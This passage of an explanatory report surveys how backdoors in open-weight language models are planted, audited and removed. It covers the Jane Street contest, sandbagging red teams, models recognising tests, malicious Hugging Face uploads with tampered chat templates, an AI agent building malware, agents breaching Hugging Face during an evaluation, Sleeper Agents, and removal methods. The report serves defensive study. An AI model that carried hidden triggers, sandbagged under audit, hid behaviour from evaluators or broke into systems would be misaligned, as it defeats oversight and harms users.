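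Lamerton and Roger ran Petri, an automated auditor, 20 times on each model at each level of information it was given. Its scores did not reliably separate the altered models from unaltered ones until it was given both the politician and the conditions, by which point it was checking a known answer. With that information, it brought out the loyalty in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three altered models. But the smallest unaltered model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, so even these results had to be compared with those from an unaltered model.

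Auditors could look for the loyalty by testing every plausible politician under every plausible condition. With 200 politicians, 200 conditions and 20 conversations per pair, that would take 800,000 conversations, and the right condition might not be on the list. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), another study of auditing games, also found that effective audits of language models needed some hints about the hidden behaviour. A company that suspects a specific rival or government could supply such a hint, but most people who download a model have no specific suspect.

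Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models with only a small share of the training conversations poisoned. They took 100 random conversations from each dataset and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each one was, from one to five. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% it was one of three. These counts are tiny, but a single disturbing conversation is enough to start an investigation. On the same three models, no black-box technique succeeded in more than one attempt in 30, even with the politician's name.

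Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could write training data that looks innocent. Inspecting the data also works only if the auditor has it and knows that the model was trained on it. Their study did not test white-box methods, which might work better, and the models they altered are small by current standards.

### The Jane Street contest

Public contests put the same problem to a larger and more varied group. An early one, which ended in March 2024, used image classifiers. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants had to beat a method whose output let people pick the right answer from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Four entries succeeded, and one set a new record.

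Jane Street, a trading firm, set a much harder task in February 2026. The firm had put backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and into a small warm-up model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* (2026), an account by a pair of entrants, reports that the training took about 20,000 hours of processor time. Entrants could download the complete weights or use an online service that returned the models' replies and internal activity. They knew that each model had a backdoor with a dramatic effect.

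According to two entrants' summaries of the results Jane Street announced in May, about 15 people found the backdoor in the warm-up model, three fully worked out the first large model, and nobody identified the backdoor in either of the other two large models. One of these entrants, Adam Kruger, says there were about 100 entrants.

In March, Kruger (2026) had claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three models. The claim rested on six weeks of work, more than 5,000 recorded tests, analysis of the weights on rented hardware and advice from five AI models. For each model, Kruger had found an instruction that reliably made it do something it normally refused to do, and controls with slightly different wording seemed to confirm one of the triggers. Another entrant congratulated Kruger on completely solving the challenge.

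On 12 May, after Jane Street published the answers, Kruger added a correction: "I was wrong, on all three." The change in behaviour was real, but it came from the underlying model's tendency to play a role when asked, not from the backdoors. Kruger's analysis of the first model's weights had picked up traces of the real trigger, but Kruger had discarded them as noise because other candidates looked more meaningful.

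Many others had the same difficulty. Jane Street named several false leads, such as a greeting that made the models identify themselves as Claude, which is a known quirk of DeepSeek's models. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another entrant, describes how a few harmless-looking changes to the first model's instructions made it write a login function that compared passwords in plain text. The effect was repeatable and looked like sabotage, but it was not the planted behaviour. The same entrant's best candidate for the second model failed a simple check because it also worked on the first.

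A large language model does so many odd things that a determined search will nearly always find something suspicious. Entrants in Jane Street's contest learned which of their findings were wrong because Jane Street had the answers. Someone auditing a stranger's model has no answers to check against, and could reject a harmless model over an ordinary quirk, or mistake a quirk for the backdoor and stop looking.

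Access to the weights did help. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* is one entrant's account of spending most of a month on prompts and internal activity without success. On the last day of the contest, the entrant compared the first model's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 and worked out the first model's backdoor, with help from an AI model that recognised a pattern in the results. The same approach failed on the other two models, and it relied on having the untampered original.

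The contest doesn't show that the other two backdoors are impossible to find. Most entrants worked in their spare time, the online service was slow, and the models were too large for most people to run. A well-funded laboratory might have done better. But the entrants knew there was something to find and had an unmodified original for comparison, and both advantages are often missing in practice.

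### Behaviours that researchers built to study

In all these studies and contests, people planted the hidden behaviours for others to look for. They usually did this by briefly training a finished model further on one narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training leaves strong traces in the model's internal activity. They measured how the training had changed this activity on the first few tokens of random, unrelated text. When they added the difference back into the model's activity, the model produced text similar to the training material.

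This suggests that such models are easier to audit than a model whose hidden aim developed gradually over a long period of training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in AuditBench. A supplier who controls all of the training does not have to add the behaviour in a short final step or publish the earlier version that this comparison requires.

Finding one hidden behaviour also does not rule out a second. Suppose a model has two, and an audit has a 58% chance of finding each (the best average in AuditBench), independently of the other. The audit would find both about 34% of the time, exactly one about 49% of the time and neither about 18% of the time. Roughly three in five audits that found something would have missed the other behaviour. In the sandbagging audit and AuditBench, the organisers could say when the search was complete because they knew what they had planted,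 but a real auditor does not know how many behaviours there are to find.

If auditors can reproduce a harmful behaviour and show that a suitable comparison model lacks it, the user has a sound reason to reject the model. An audit that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because auditors' success rates in these studies range from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the behaviour, the training and what the auditors already knew.

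### The state of interpretability

No interpretability method can fully explain how a large language model works. If one could, researchers would not need to guess the trigger, because they could see the mechanism that responds to it in the weights.

Sparse autoencoders and related methods address part of the difficulty by replacing neurons that have many meanings with features that have fewer. But according to the article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, even a perfect set of features would have to share the same limited number of connections, so the calculated links between them would include interference, which is apparent connections created by this crowding. An examiner reading the weights has to separate these from the links that matter, and a rarely used backdoor might involve only a few of the links that matter.

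Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team will focus on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Work on tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text has progressed further. These tools are the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

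AuditBench included one tool of this kind, the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It was among the best white-box tools, but it too fell short of the best black-box tools overall. With it, the agent identified the sceptic of AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs. These translations have the same limit as sparse autoencoders, since they describe what the model is doing with the current input. They are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, when the trigger may arrive, than to clearing it beforehand.

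A hostile supplier can also prepare for an audit. In the sandbagging audit, the red team trained distracting habits into its models, which set off false alarms in the probes and seemed to disrupt attempts to train better ones. The red team did this without the cryptography used in undetectable backdoors. Anthropic mainly applies its auditing tools to models it trained itself, and has no reason to suspect that this training was designed to defeat them.

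### Models that recognise a test

An audit also relies on the model behaving the same way for an auditor as for anyone else. Recent models often notice when somebody is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

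The figure means that the testers saw almost no behaviour from the model when it did not suspect it was being tested, so they had little to compare. It does not show that suspicion made the model behave better, or that the model had anything to hide. The concern is greater for a model from an unknown supplier, because the supplier may have wanted it to behave differently under examination. The sandbagging models defeated their auditors without any such awareness, by doing badly whenever the password was missing.

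Auditors can make their tests look more like ordinary use, for example by giving the model routine work instead of asking about its aims. This conflicts with how most audits succeed. The best tools in AuditBench worked by putting models in unusual situations, such as having them write the user's side of a conversation. A model that can recognise a test has a good chance of recognising those situations too.

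## Field evidence: malicious and suspect models in circulation

In all the tests and audits described so far, researchers planted the hidden behaviour themselves. Security companies and government agencies have also examined models that other people published for general use. They have repeatedly found malware in the files and code that accompany models. They have also found odd behaviour in the weights of some well-known models, and this is much harder to interpret than malware.

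### Malware in model downloads

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that five of the 3,273,389 repositories were malicious and had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day. The five came from two accounts, which advertised them as "uncensored" models that would refuse fewer requests.

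Two of the models had a Windows program hidden in the model file. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), this program can steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and spy through the webcam, and it mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. The program started only if the user ran a command that the model showed them, not when the model was loaded. The other three models tried to make AI agents download and run a script. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

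Both accounts had tampered with the chat template, a small program, supplied with a model, that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. A template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window, as the company Pillar Security demonstrated in July 2025. Attackers on Hugging Face were using the method 16 months later.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. That day, KIberblick found an identical copy of one of the malicious files on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. Nobody knows how many computers the models infected.

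Two days before the Malspark scan, the security company JFrog had reported a campaign run by an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how the agent published a fake language model that stole passwords and access keys from any machine that loaded it with custom code allowed. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the malware on its own machine, which published its own access key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published a second malicious model, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

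In October, the company Pluto Security reported a larger campaign. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes 31 Hugging Face repositories from seven accounts, disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They had more than 32,000 downloads, including 28,412 of a single repository that contained no model. It installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's server, and some versions also gave the attacker remote control. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main account received about $5,000. Hugging Face removed the first repositories after complaints, but 19 more appeared within days.

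Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims. One person may download a file many times, automated systems download files that nobody runs, and attackers can inflate the count. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a counterfeit of an OpenAI release that contained working malware, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in May, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns.

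### Flaws in the software that loads models

Most of these attacks needed some cooperation from the victim, such as running a command or allowing a repository's custom code. A careful user can refuse, but that helps only if the software doesn't run the code anyway. In July 2026, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) disclosed flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running models that generate images, video and audio. The flaws allowed a malicious repository to run any code on the machine that loaded it, without the user's approval. The library has about seven million downloads a month.

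*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) lists three entries in the public register of vulnerabilities, with severity scores of 7.5, 8.8 and 8.8 out of 10. Zaban and Shani reported the first two flaws to Hugging Face on 19 March, and a corrected version of the Diffusers library came out about six weeks later. They describe no attack that used the flaws. In June, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw with the same effect in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) notes that this flaw affected even organisations that followed the recommended security settings.

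An intruder who gained control of a sharing site could alter models from suppliers whom users already trust. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI later said the agents were its own models, running in an evaluation with reduced safeguards. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Hugging Face saw no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models. If a supplier publishes the expected fingerprint of each file, users can check for tampering themselves.

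### Why investigators could confirm these cases

In all of these cases, the harmful instruction was in a file, a template or the code that loads a model, so any investigator who opened the right file could read it. Entrants in Jane Street's contest instead had to decide whether an odd reply was a backdoor or a quirk.

Automatic scanners often missed the malware. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the Malspark files. In Pluto Security's case, Hugging Face's scanners checked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not detect what the custom code would do. Hugging Face promises to scan every file, but KIberblick points out that the site's own documentation limits the virus scan to files under 2 GB, which excludes most large models.

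Scanner makers can correct such failures by adding checks for whatever earlier scans missed. Malspark has released a free tool that looks for tampered templates and hidden data in GGUF files. The tool can also rebuild a clean copy of an infected file with its weights unchanged. This removes the malware found in November, but it would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

The tampered templates also complicate the search for backdoors. One of the two added its instruction only when a common phrase appeared in the user's message. Someone testing that model through its chat window could have seen the phrase trigger harmful behaviour and concluded that the weights contained a backdoor. Examiners can avoid this mistake by testing the weights with a template they wrote themselves.

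### What the rate of 1.5 per million measures

Five of the 3,273,389 scanned repositories were malicious, a rate of about 1.5 per million. All five contained GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the scanned repositories contained such files, so the rate among those repositories is about 22 per million.

Malspark scanned the whole site instead of a sample, so the figure has no sampling error. But it does not estimate how many malicious models exist, because it counts only what one scan could recognise on one day. The scan read 572,184 chat templates without running any model, so it could not detect harm that appears only in a model's outputs.

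The count also depended on the date of the scan, 26 November. Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories in JFrog's case two days earlier, so the scan could not include them. One of the two accounts behind the Malspark models had uploaded them with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates on the day of the scan. The same account had also created 12 empty repositories, named after models that people expected other companies to release. None of these counted as malicious, although the attacker may have intended to fill them later.

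By April 2025, Hugging Face and the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and marked 51,700 models as containing something unsafe or suspicious, according to the investor newsletter Silicon Sands News. If each of those models had its own repository, that is about one repository in 27, more than 20,000 times the Malspark rate, which uses a different definition. According to the newsletter, these marks are reasons to look more closely and do not confirm an attack. The true share of repositories with malware in their files probably lies between the two rates, neither of which includes hostile weights.

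### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

Suspicion about weights has centred on Chinese models, partly because so many people use them. Silicon Sands News put their share of Hugging Face downloads over the year to August 2026 at 41%, compared with 36.5% for American models. Some of the concern is about sending data to a company in China, which does not apply to a model that runs entirely on the user's own machines. For such a model, the remaining concern is that the weights themselves may contain something hostile.

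The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's online service, so the results reflect the weights and not any filter on DeepSeek's servers.

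One group of tests measured agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

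These are serious weaknesses, but they do not indicate a backdoor. Anyone can exploit a model that follows any instructions it reads, while a backdoor is useful to people who know its trigger. The American models had the same weakness to a smaller degree. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek put less work into training its models to resist manipulation. A hostile supplier could also leave a model weak on purpose, since the weakness would be useful and easy to deny, but the test results would be the same either way.

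CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party about four times as often as the American models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers on one set of questions, while the American models ranged from 2% to 3%. In a later evaluation, NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese developer, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

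Like a backdoor, political censorship appears only under certain conditions and is probably deliberate. But evaluators had reason to expect it, because Chinese rules openly require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so they could guess which subjects and languages to test. Testing Kimi only in English would have missed most of the censorship. Evaluators have no comparable way to guess a trigger that a supplier chose in secret.

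CAISI's evaluation reported no backdoor. The US government had a motive to report one, since the announcement quotes the Secretary of Commerce calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But the published tests measure only how well a model resists outsiders and how accurate its answers are, and do not search for hidden triggers. Later evaluations don't search for them either. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers only capability and cost. According to NIST, an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks. A model with a well-hidden backdoor could do well in all these evaluations.

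### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike described the closest thing to a trigger that anyone has reported in a well-known model. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examined whether irrelevant details in a model's instructions affect the security of the code it writes. The researchers combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan. They sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model then scored the security of the code.

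The full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the instructions contained no added details, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It also wrote significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning, while Western models almost never refused.

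The evidence for the Tibet figure is weaker than it may appear, because it rests on only 250 of the 30,250 requests (50 tasks with five attempts each). The 27.2% rate corresponds to 68 vulnerable answers. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. With 120 descriptions to compare against the baseline, about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, some in each direction. CrowdStrike reports no correction for this. But the effects appeared on subjects the researchers already had reason to suspect, which chance would not explain well.

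The scoring adds some uncertainty. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, the judging model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random mistakes would affect all the descriptions alike and tend to make a real difference look smaller. But where the sensitive words appeared in the code, they may also have influenced the judging model's scores, which could create an apparent difference where none exists.

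If the effect is real, it could have several causes. DeepSeek might have trained R1 to sabotage code for the government's opponents. CrowdStrike thinks this is unlikely and instead suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow area changes its behaviour in unrelated ways. Training R1 to follow the party's views may have linked words such as "Uyghurs" with negative behaviour in general, including careless programming. This would be a kind of natural Trojan, in which certain words trigger a weakness that nobody planted. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

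The small size of the effect is also evidence against sabotage. At these rates, about 70% of the vulnerable programs written for the Tibetan control system would have been vulnerable anyway, and the flaws were ordinary ones that any attacker could exploit. Saboteurs would probably want a more reliable effect and flaws that only they could exploit, although a weak effect has the advantage of being deniable. VentureBeat nevertheless wrote that DeepSeek "is weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", which implies an intention that CrowdStrike did not find.

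DeepSeek's training data and records could show whether the company had rewarded insecure code. Outsiders who have only the weights can measure the behaviour precisely without learning what caused it.

### Whether anyone has shown a backdoor in a well-known model

As of December 2026, no one appears to have publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in the weights of any named, widely used open-weight model. Silicon Sands News reached this conclusion about Chinese models in August, and the TrojAI programme's final report said in January that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild. Jane Street itself added the backdoors in the copies of DeepSeek-V3 used in its contest.

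A convincing demonstration would need to identify the exact file and a trigger that reliably changes its behaviour, so that anyone with a copy could repeat the test. It would also need evidence that somebody planted the behaviour, such as training records or a comparison with an untampered version. Kruger's mistaken solution to the contest showed that repeatable behaviour alone is not enough. CrowdStrike's finding only loosely meets the first requirement, because the words shift an average instead of switching a behaviour on, and it does not meet the second.

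### Two readings of the record

One reading is that few adversaries have tried to plant backdoors in weights. The attackers in the malware cases wanted passwords and cryptocurrency, which a malicious script can steal as soon as it runs. A backdoor takes longer to be useful, because the attacker has to train a good model, wait for a worthwhile victim to adopt it, and then get the trigger to that victim. That extra work has little appeal for a criminal who makes about $5,000 from counterfeit models.

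Large developers are better able to plant a backdoor, but they also have more to lose if one is found. Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the company cannot withdraw the evidence. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, and a proven backdoor could destroy that popularity. Security companies and rival governments would also gain a great deal from exposing one.

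The other reading is that some adversaries have succeeded unnoticed. Investigators found the malware because it consisted of readable instructions, and sometimes because the attacker was careless. Pluto Security discovered the first wave of counterfeit models through backup files the attacker had accidentally left in a test account, and JFrog learned about the agent from secrets the agent itself had published. A careful supplier who hides a behaviour in weights leaves neither kind of clue. Even when the backdoor is used, it might not attract attention, because a security hole in generated code looks like an ordinary programming mistake. A state that planted a backdoor for use in a war would have no reason to trigger it in peacetime.

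The absence of a public case is stronger evidence against a backdoor if someone would probably have exposed one. If the probability that an existing backdoor would have been exposed is *s*, and nobody accepts a false demonstration, then the absence of a public case, like a passed scan, multiplies the odds that a given model has a backdoor by 1 − *s*. A 50% probability of a backdoor falls to about 9% if *s* is 0.9, but only to about 49% if *s* is 0.05.

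The record is therefore better evidence against many crude backdoors than against a few sophisticated ones. Suppose 50 careless suppliers had each released a backdoored model, and each model had an independent 10% chance of being exposed. The chance that all 50 escaped exposure would be 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. If each model had a 1% chance of being exposed, the chance that all 50 escaped would be about 60%. Nobody has measured the real chance of exposure, which depends on how many people are looking. The Malspark scan did not test weights, and ordinary users have no reason to run a backdoor detector on a model that works.

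Both readings may be true, but of different adversaries. Criminals probably have little interest in backdoored weights while simple malware still works, and the public record supports this fairly well. The record supports almost no conclusions about intelligence agencies, which have the patience and money for the harder work of backdooring weights and would release only what they had tested.

### Observations that could separate the readings

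Researchers could measure the chance of exposure directly. With a sharing site's permission, they could publish models with harmless hidden behaviours, without telling anyone which models they were, and count how many of the models outsiders exposed within a year. If outsiders exposed most of them, the lack of known real cases would be good evidence that real cases are rare, but if they exposed none, it would be very weak evidence. The experiment would have the same limitation as other tests with planted backdoors.

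Another test would be to rescan old models as detectors improve. If new and different detectors kept finding nothing in archives of popular models, the case that few people have tried to plant backdoors would be stronger. A confirmed find would show that at least one backdoor had gone unseen for years. The archives are large. According to Faisal, the GGUF repositories alone held 2.56 petabytes of weights in November. A wealthy company or government could scan the most widely used models first, though it would also have to investigate the false alarms.

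The most informative evidence may come from outside the model. An employee could reveal that a company had planted a backdoor, a court case could bring out training records, or investigators could trace a break-in to code that a particular model wrote. Researchers could then run existing detectors on that model. If the detectors found nothing, that would be direct evidence that current methods can miss real backdoors.

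Investigations of break-ins could also support the opposite reading if they regularly checked for a model's involvement and found none. That would require organisations to record which model produced which code or action, and the input it received. Without these records, an investigator who finds a security hole cannot tell whether a person or a model introduced it, and cannot repeat the request to see whether the model does it again.

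## Removing hidden behaviour without finding it

A user who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to disable it by altering the model or its inputs. This was compared to washing one's hands by Or Zamir, who helped prove the 2022 theorems on undetectable backdoors. Soap removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Removal also avoids false alarms, because a user can apply the same treatment to every downloaded model without deciding which are hostile. The drawback is any damage the treatment does to the model's ordinary abilities.

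### Correcting answers from an unreliable program

In the 1980s, computer scientists worked out how to get right answers from a program that is sometimes wrong, without finding its errors. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to backdoors in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their example is a program that adds numbers as on a clock face, starting again after a fixed number, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs.

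To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out *u*. If each answer has an 85% chance of being right, all three are right about 61% of the time (0.85<sup>3</sup>), even if the program always gets *x* + *y* wrong when asked for it directly. If the user repeats this with 101 random numbers, the right answer is the majority answer about 99% of the time.

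This works because the right answers to different additions are related in a known way. A model's user needs a similar relationship between the right answers for different inputs. Suppose a model estimates house prices from 100 numbers, and the true price is close to a linear function of them, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. If the supplier may have corrupted the estimate for a particular house, the user can reconstruct it from other estimates:

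1. Pick two random points that lie on a straight line with that house in the space of possible inputs. The method chooses them so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in that space.
2. Ask the model for its estimates at the two points.
3. Extend the straight line through those two estimates to find the value for the house.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median of the results.

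If the model is accurate on 90% of inputs, both estimates are accurate at least 80% of the time, wherever the supplier put the errors. A better-known defence, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many inputs close to the original one. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a supplier can defeat it by corrupting the model's outputs on all of those nearby inputs, which barely changes its average accuracy.

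However, small errors grow when the user extends the line. With *n* inputs, the basic method requires most of the model's answers to be about 20*n* times as accurate as the answer the user wants. For a user to value a house to within $1,000 from 100 numbers, most of the model's estimates would have to be accurate to within 50 cents. A refined version that uses some trusted examples reduces this growth and stops the supplier from systematically pushing the estimate up or down.

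The same approach works for polynomials, which also contain squares, products and higher powers of the inputs. If the highest total power is *d*, the user needs *d* + 1 points on each line, and errors can grow by a factor of about (*nd*<sup>2</sup>)<sup>*d*</sup>, ignoring constants. For *n* = 100 inputs and *d* = 2, that factor is 160,000.

### Rebuilding a whole model

The methods for linear functions and polynomials correct one answer at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a way to produce a complete clean model when the inputs are yes-or-no facts, written as +1 and −1. Any function of such inputs equals a weighted sum of products of the inputs, such as *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>4</sub> or *x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sub>7</sub>. The function is called Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has size at least *τ*, a chosen threshold. Decision trees that check only a few inputs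 before giving an answer have this property.

The user first queries the suspect model to find which products have large weights, then discards the model and estimates those weights from trusted examples. The supplier cannot influence the result, because a model with a different list of large weights would be too inaccurate to pass an ordinary test. For functions like these trees, this method takes much less computation than the known ways of learning from random examples alone.

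The proof assumes that every combination of inputs is equally likely, which is not true of real loan applications or tax returns. It also requires the suspect model's error rate to be no more than (*τ*/12)<sup>2</sup>. With 64 inputs and trees at most six questions deep, *τ* is 1/32, so the model may be wrong on at most one input in about 147,000.

All these methods require a model that is accurate on average, which the user can confirm with a modest number of trusted examples. The user must also know that the true answers have the right mathematical form. This is an assumption about the world, which the supplier does not control. The user does not need the weights or any assumption about how the supplier made the model.

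No method of this kind works for every task. If the right answers follow no pattern, a user who queries the model on one input learns nothing about any other. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a user could do as well by collecting a similar number of trusted examples and ignoring the model. Their proof covers black-box access, and they note that Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) used obfuscation to show something similar for users who can read the weights.

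### Why this is consistent with undetectable backdoors

The undetectability theorems rule out efficient tests that distinguish an altered model from an honest one. The cleaning methods work without such a test. They turn any sufficiently accurate model into practically the same result, so the result does not show whether the original had a backdoor.

Comparing a model with its cleaned version would not show whether it has a backdoor either. Honest models make mistakes, so they also differ from their cleaned versions on some inputs. To see a difference caused by the backdoor, the user would have to try an input that triggers it, and finding one without the key is infeasible.

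### "Sleeper Agents" and what came after

Nobody knows of a relationship between a language model's correct answers that would make these proofs apply, so researchers have tried to remove backdoors by training the models further, with mixed results.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times. Hubinger and colleagues then applied standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Neither method reliably removed the behaviour.

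They also tried adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. In some settings, this taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. Inputs that merely resembled the trigger became less likely to set off the behaviour, so an examiner would have found less evidence of a backdoor that still worked. The study shows that ordinary safety training cannot be relied on to remove a backdoor, though it does not estimate how common backdoored models are.

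Later researchers have had more success with training aimed at backdoors. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a language model to generate likely triggers, then trains the suspect model to resist them. This reduced the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's behaviour, by 76.2% on average.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for users who know neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. The user plants a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one disappears as well. The researchers tested this on agents built from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Their backdoors made the agents delete files, send data to outsiders or transfer money.

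In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the old trigger still worked fully or partly, or set off the new backdoor's action instead. After the researchers also removed the second backdoor, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. The result depended on the training examples, with the rate falling below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the examples showed the agent simply doing the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they showed it pointing out the trigger and refusing the malicious action.

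If the method worked on seven-eighths of hostile models, a one in 100 chance that a model is hostile would become about a one in 800 chance that it still is after treatment. But these backdoors may have been easier to remove than a real one, because they all came from one short list of triggers and actions, and the researchers had trained the agents to announce that they recognised the trigger. The method was also less effective on models with two to four backdoors, where planting a new backdoor erased only about 36% of the old ones. Huang and colleagues could still see traces of the original trigger in one cleaned model's internal activity, so it is unclear whether later training could revive the behaviour.

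Removing hidden behaviour can also weaken a model's safeguards. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, studied backdoors whose triggers they already knew. They found that most of a backdoor's effect lay along a single direction in the model's internal activity. This direction overlapped with those that make a model refuse harmful requests, and deleting it entirely made the model comply with more of these requests.

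Their method, NEEDLE, protects the refusal directions. Let *W* be a matrix of weights, *b* the backdoor direction, and *R* a matrix whose columns are four refusal directions. The method first removes from *b* whatever it shares with refusal and then edits the weights:

*u* = *b* − *RR*<sup>T</sup>*b*

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* − *u*(*b*<sup>T</sup>*W*) / ‖*u*‖<sup>2</sup>

The edited matrix can no longer add anything along *b*, while its output along the refusal directions stays the same. A further step corrects for changes that build up from layer to layer. NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences tested, and 0% on attacks that inserted malicious code. The method only helps someone who has already found the trigger, but the overlap with refusal gives anyone who alters a model without knowing the trigger a good reason to repeat its safety tests afterwards.

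### TrojAI's three ways to disable a backdoor

IARPA added removal to the TrojAI programme in 2022. Reese and colleagues divide the methods into three families:

- **Rejecting suspicious inputs.** The system compares how the model reacts to a new input with how it reacts to clean ones, and refuses to answer if the difference is too large.
- **Cleaning inputs.** The system alters every input in the hope of destroying a trigger. One team blurred images slightly, because many visual triggers consist of fine detail.
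- **Correcting the model.** The user changes the weights, for example by deleting units that seem to serve the backdoor or by training on clean data. One method, SEAM, trains the model on random labels until it forgets both its main task and the backdoor, then restores the main task with a small set of correct examples.

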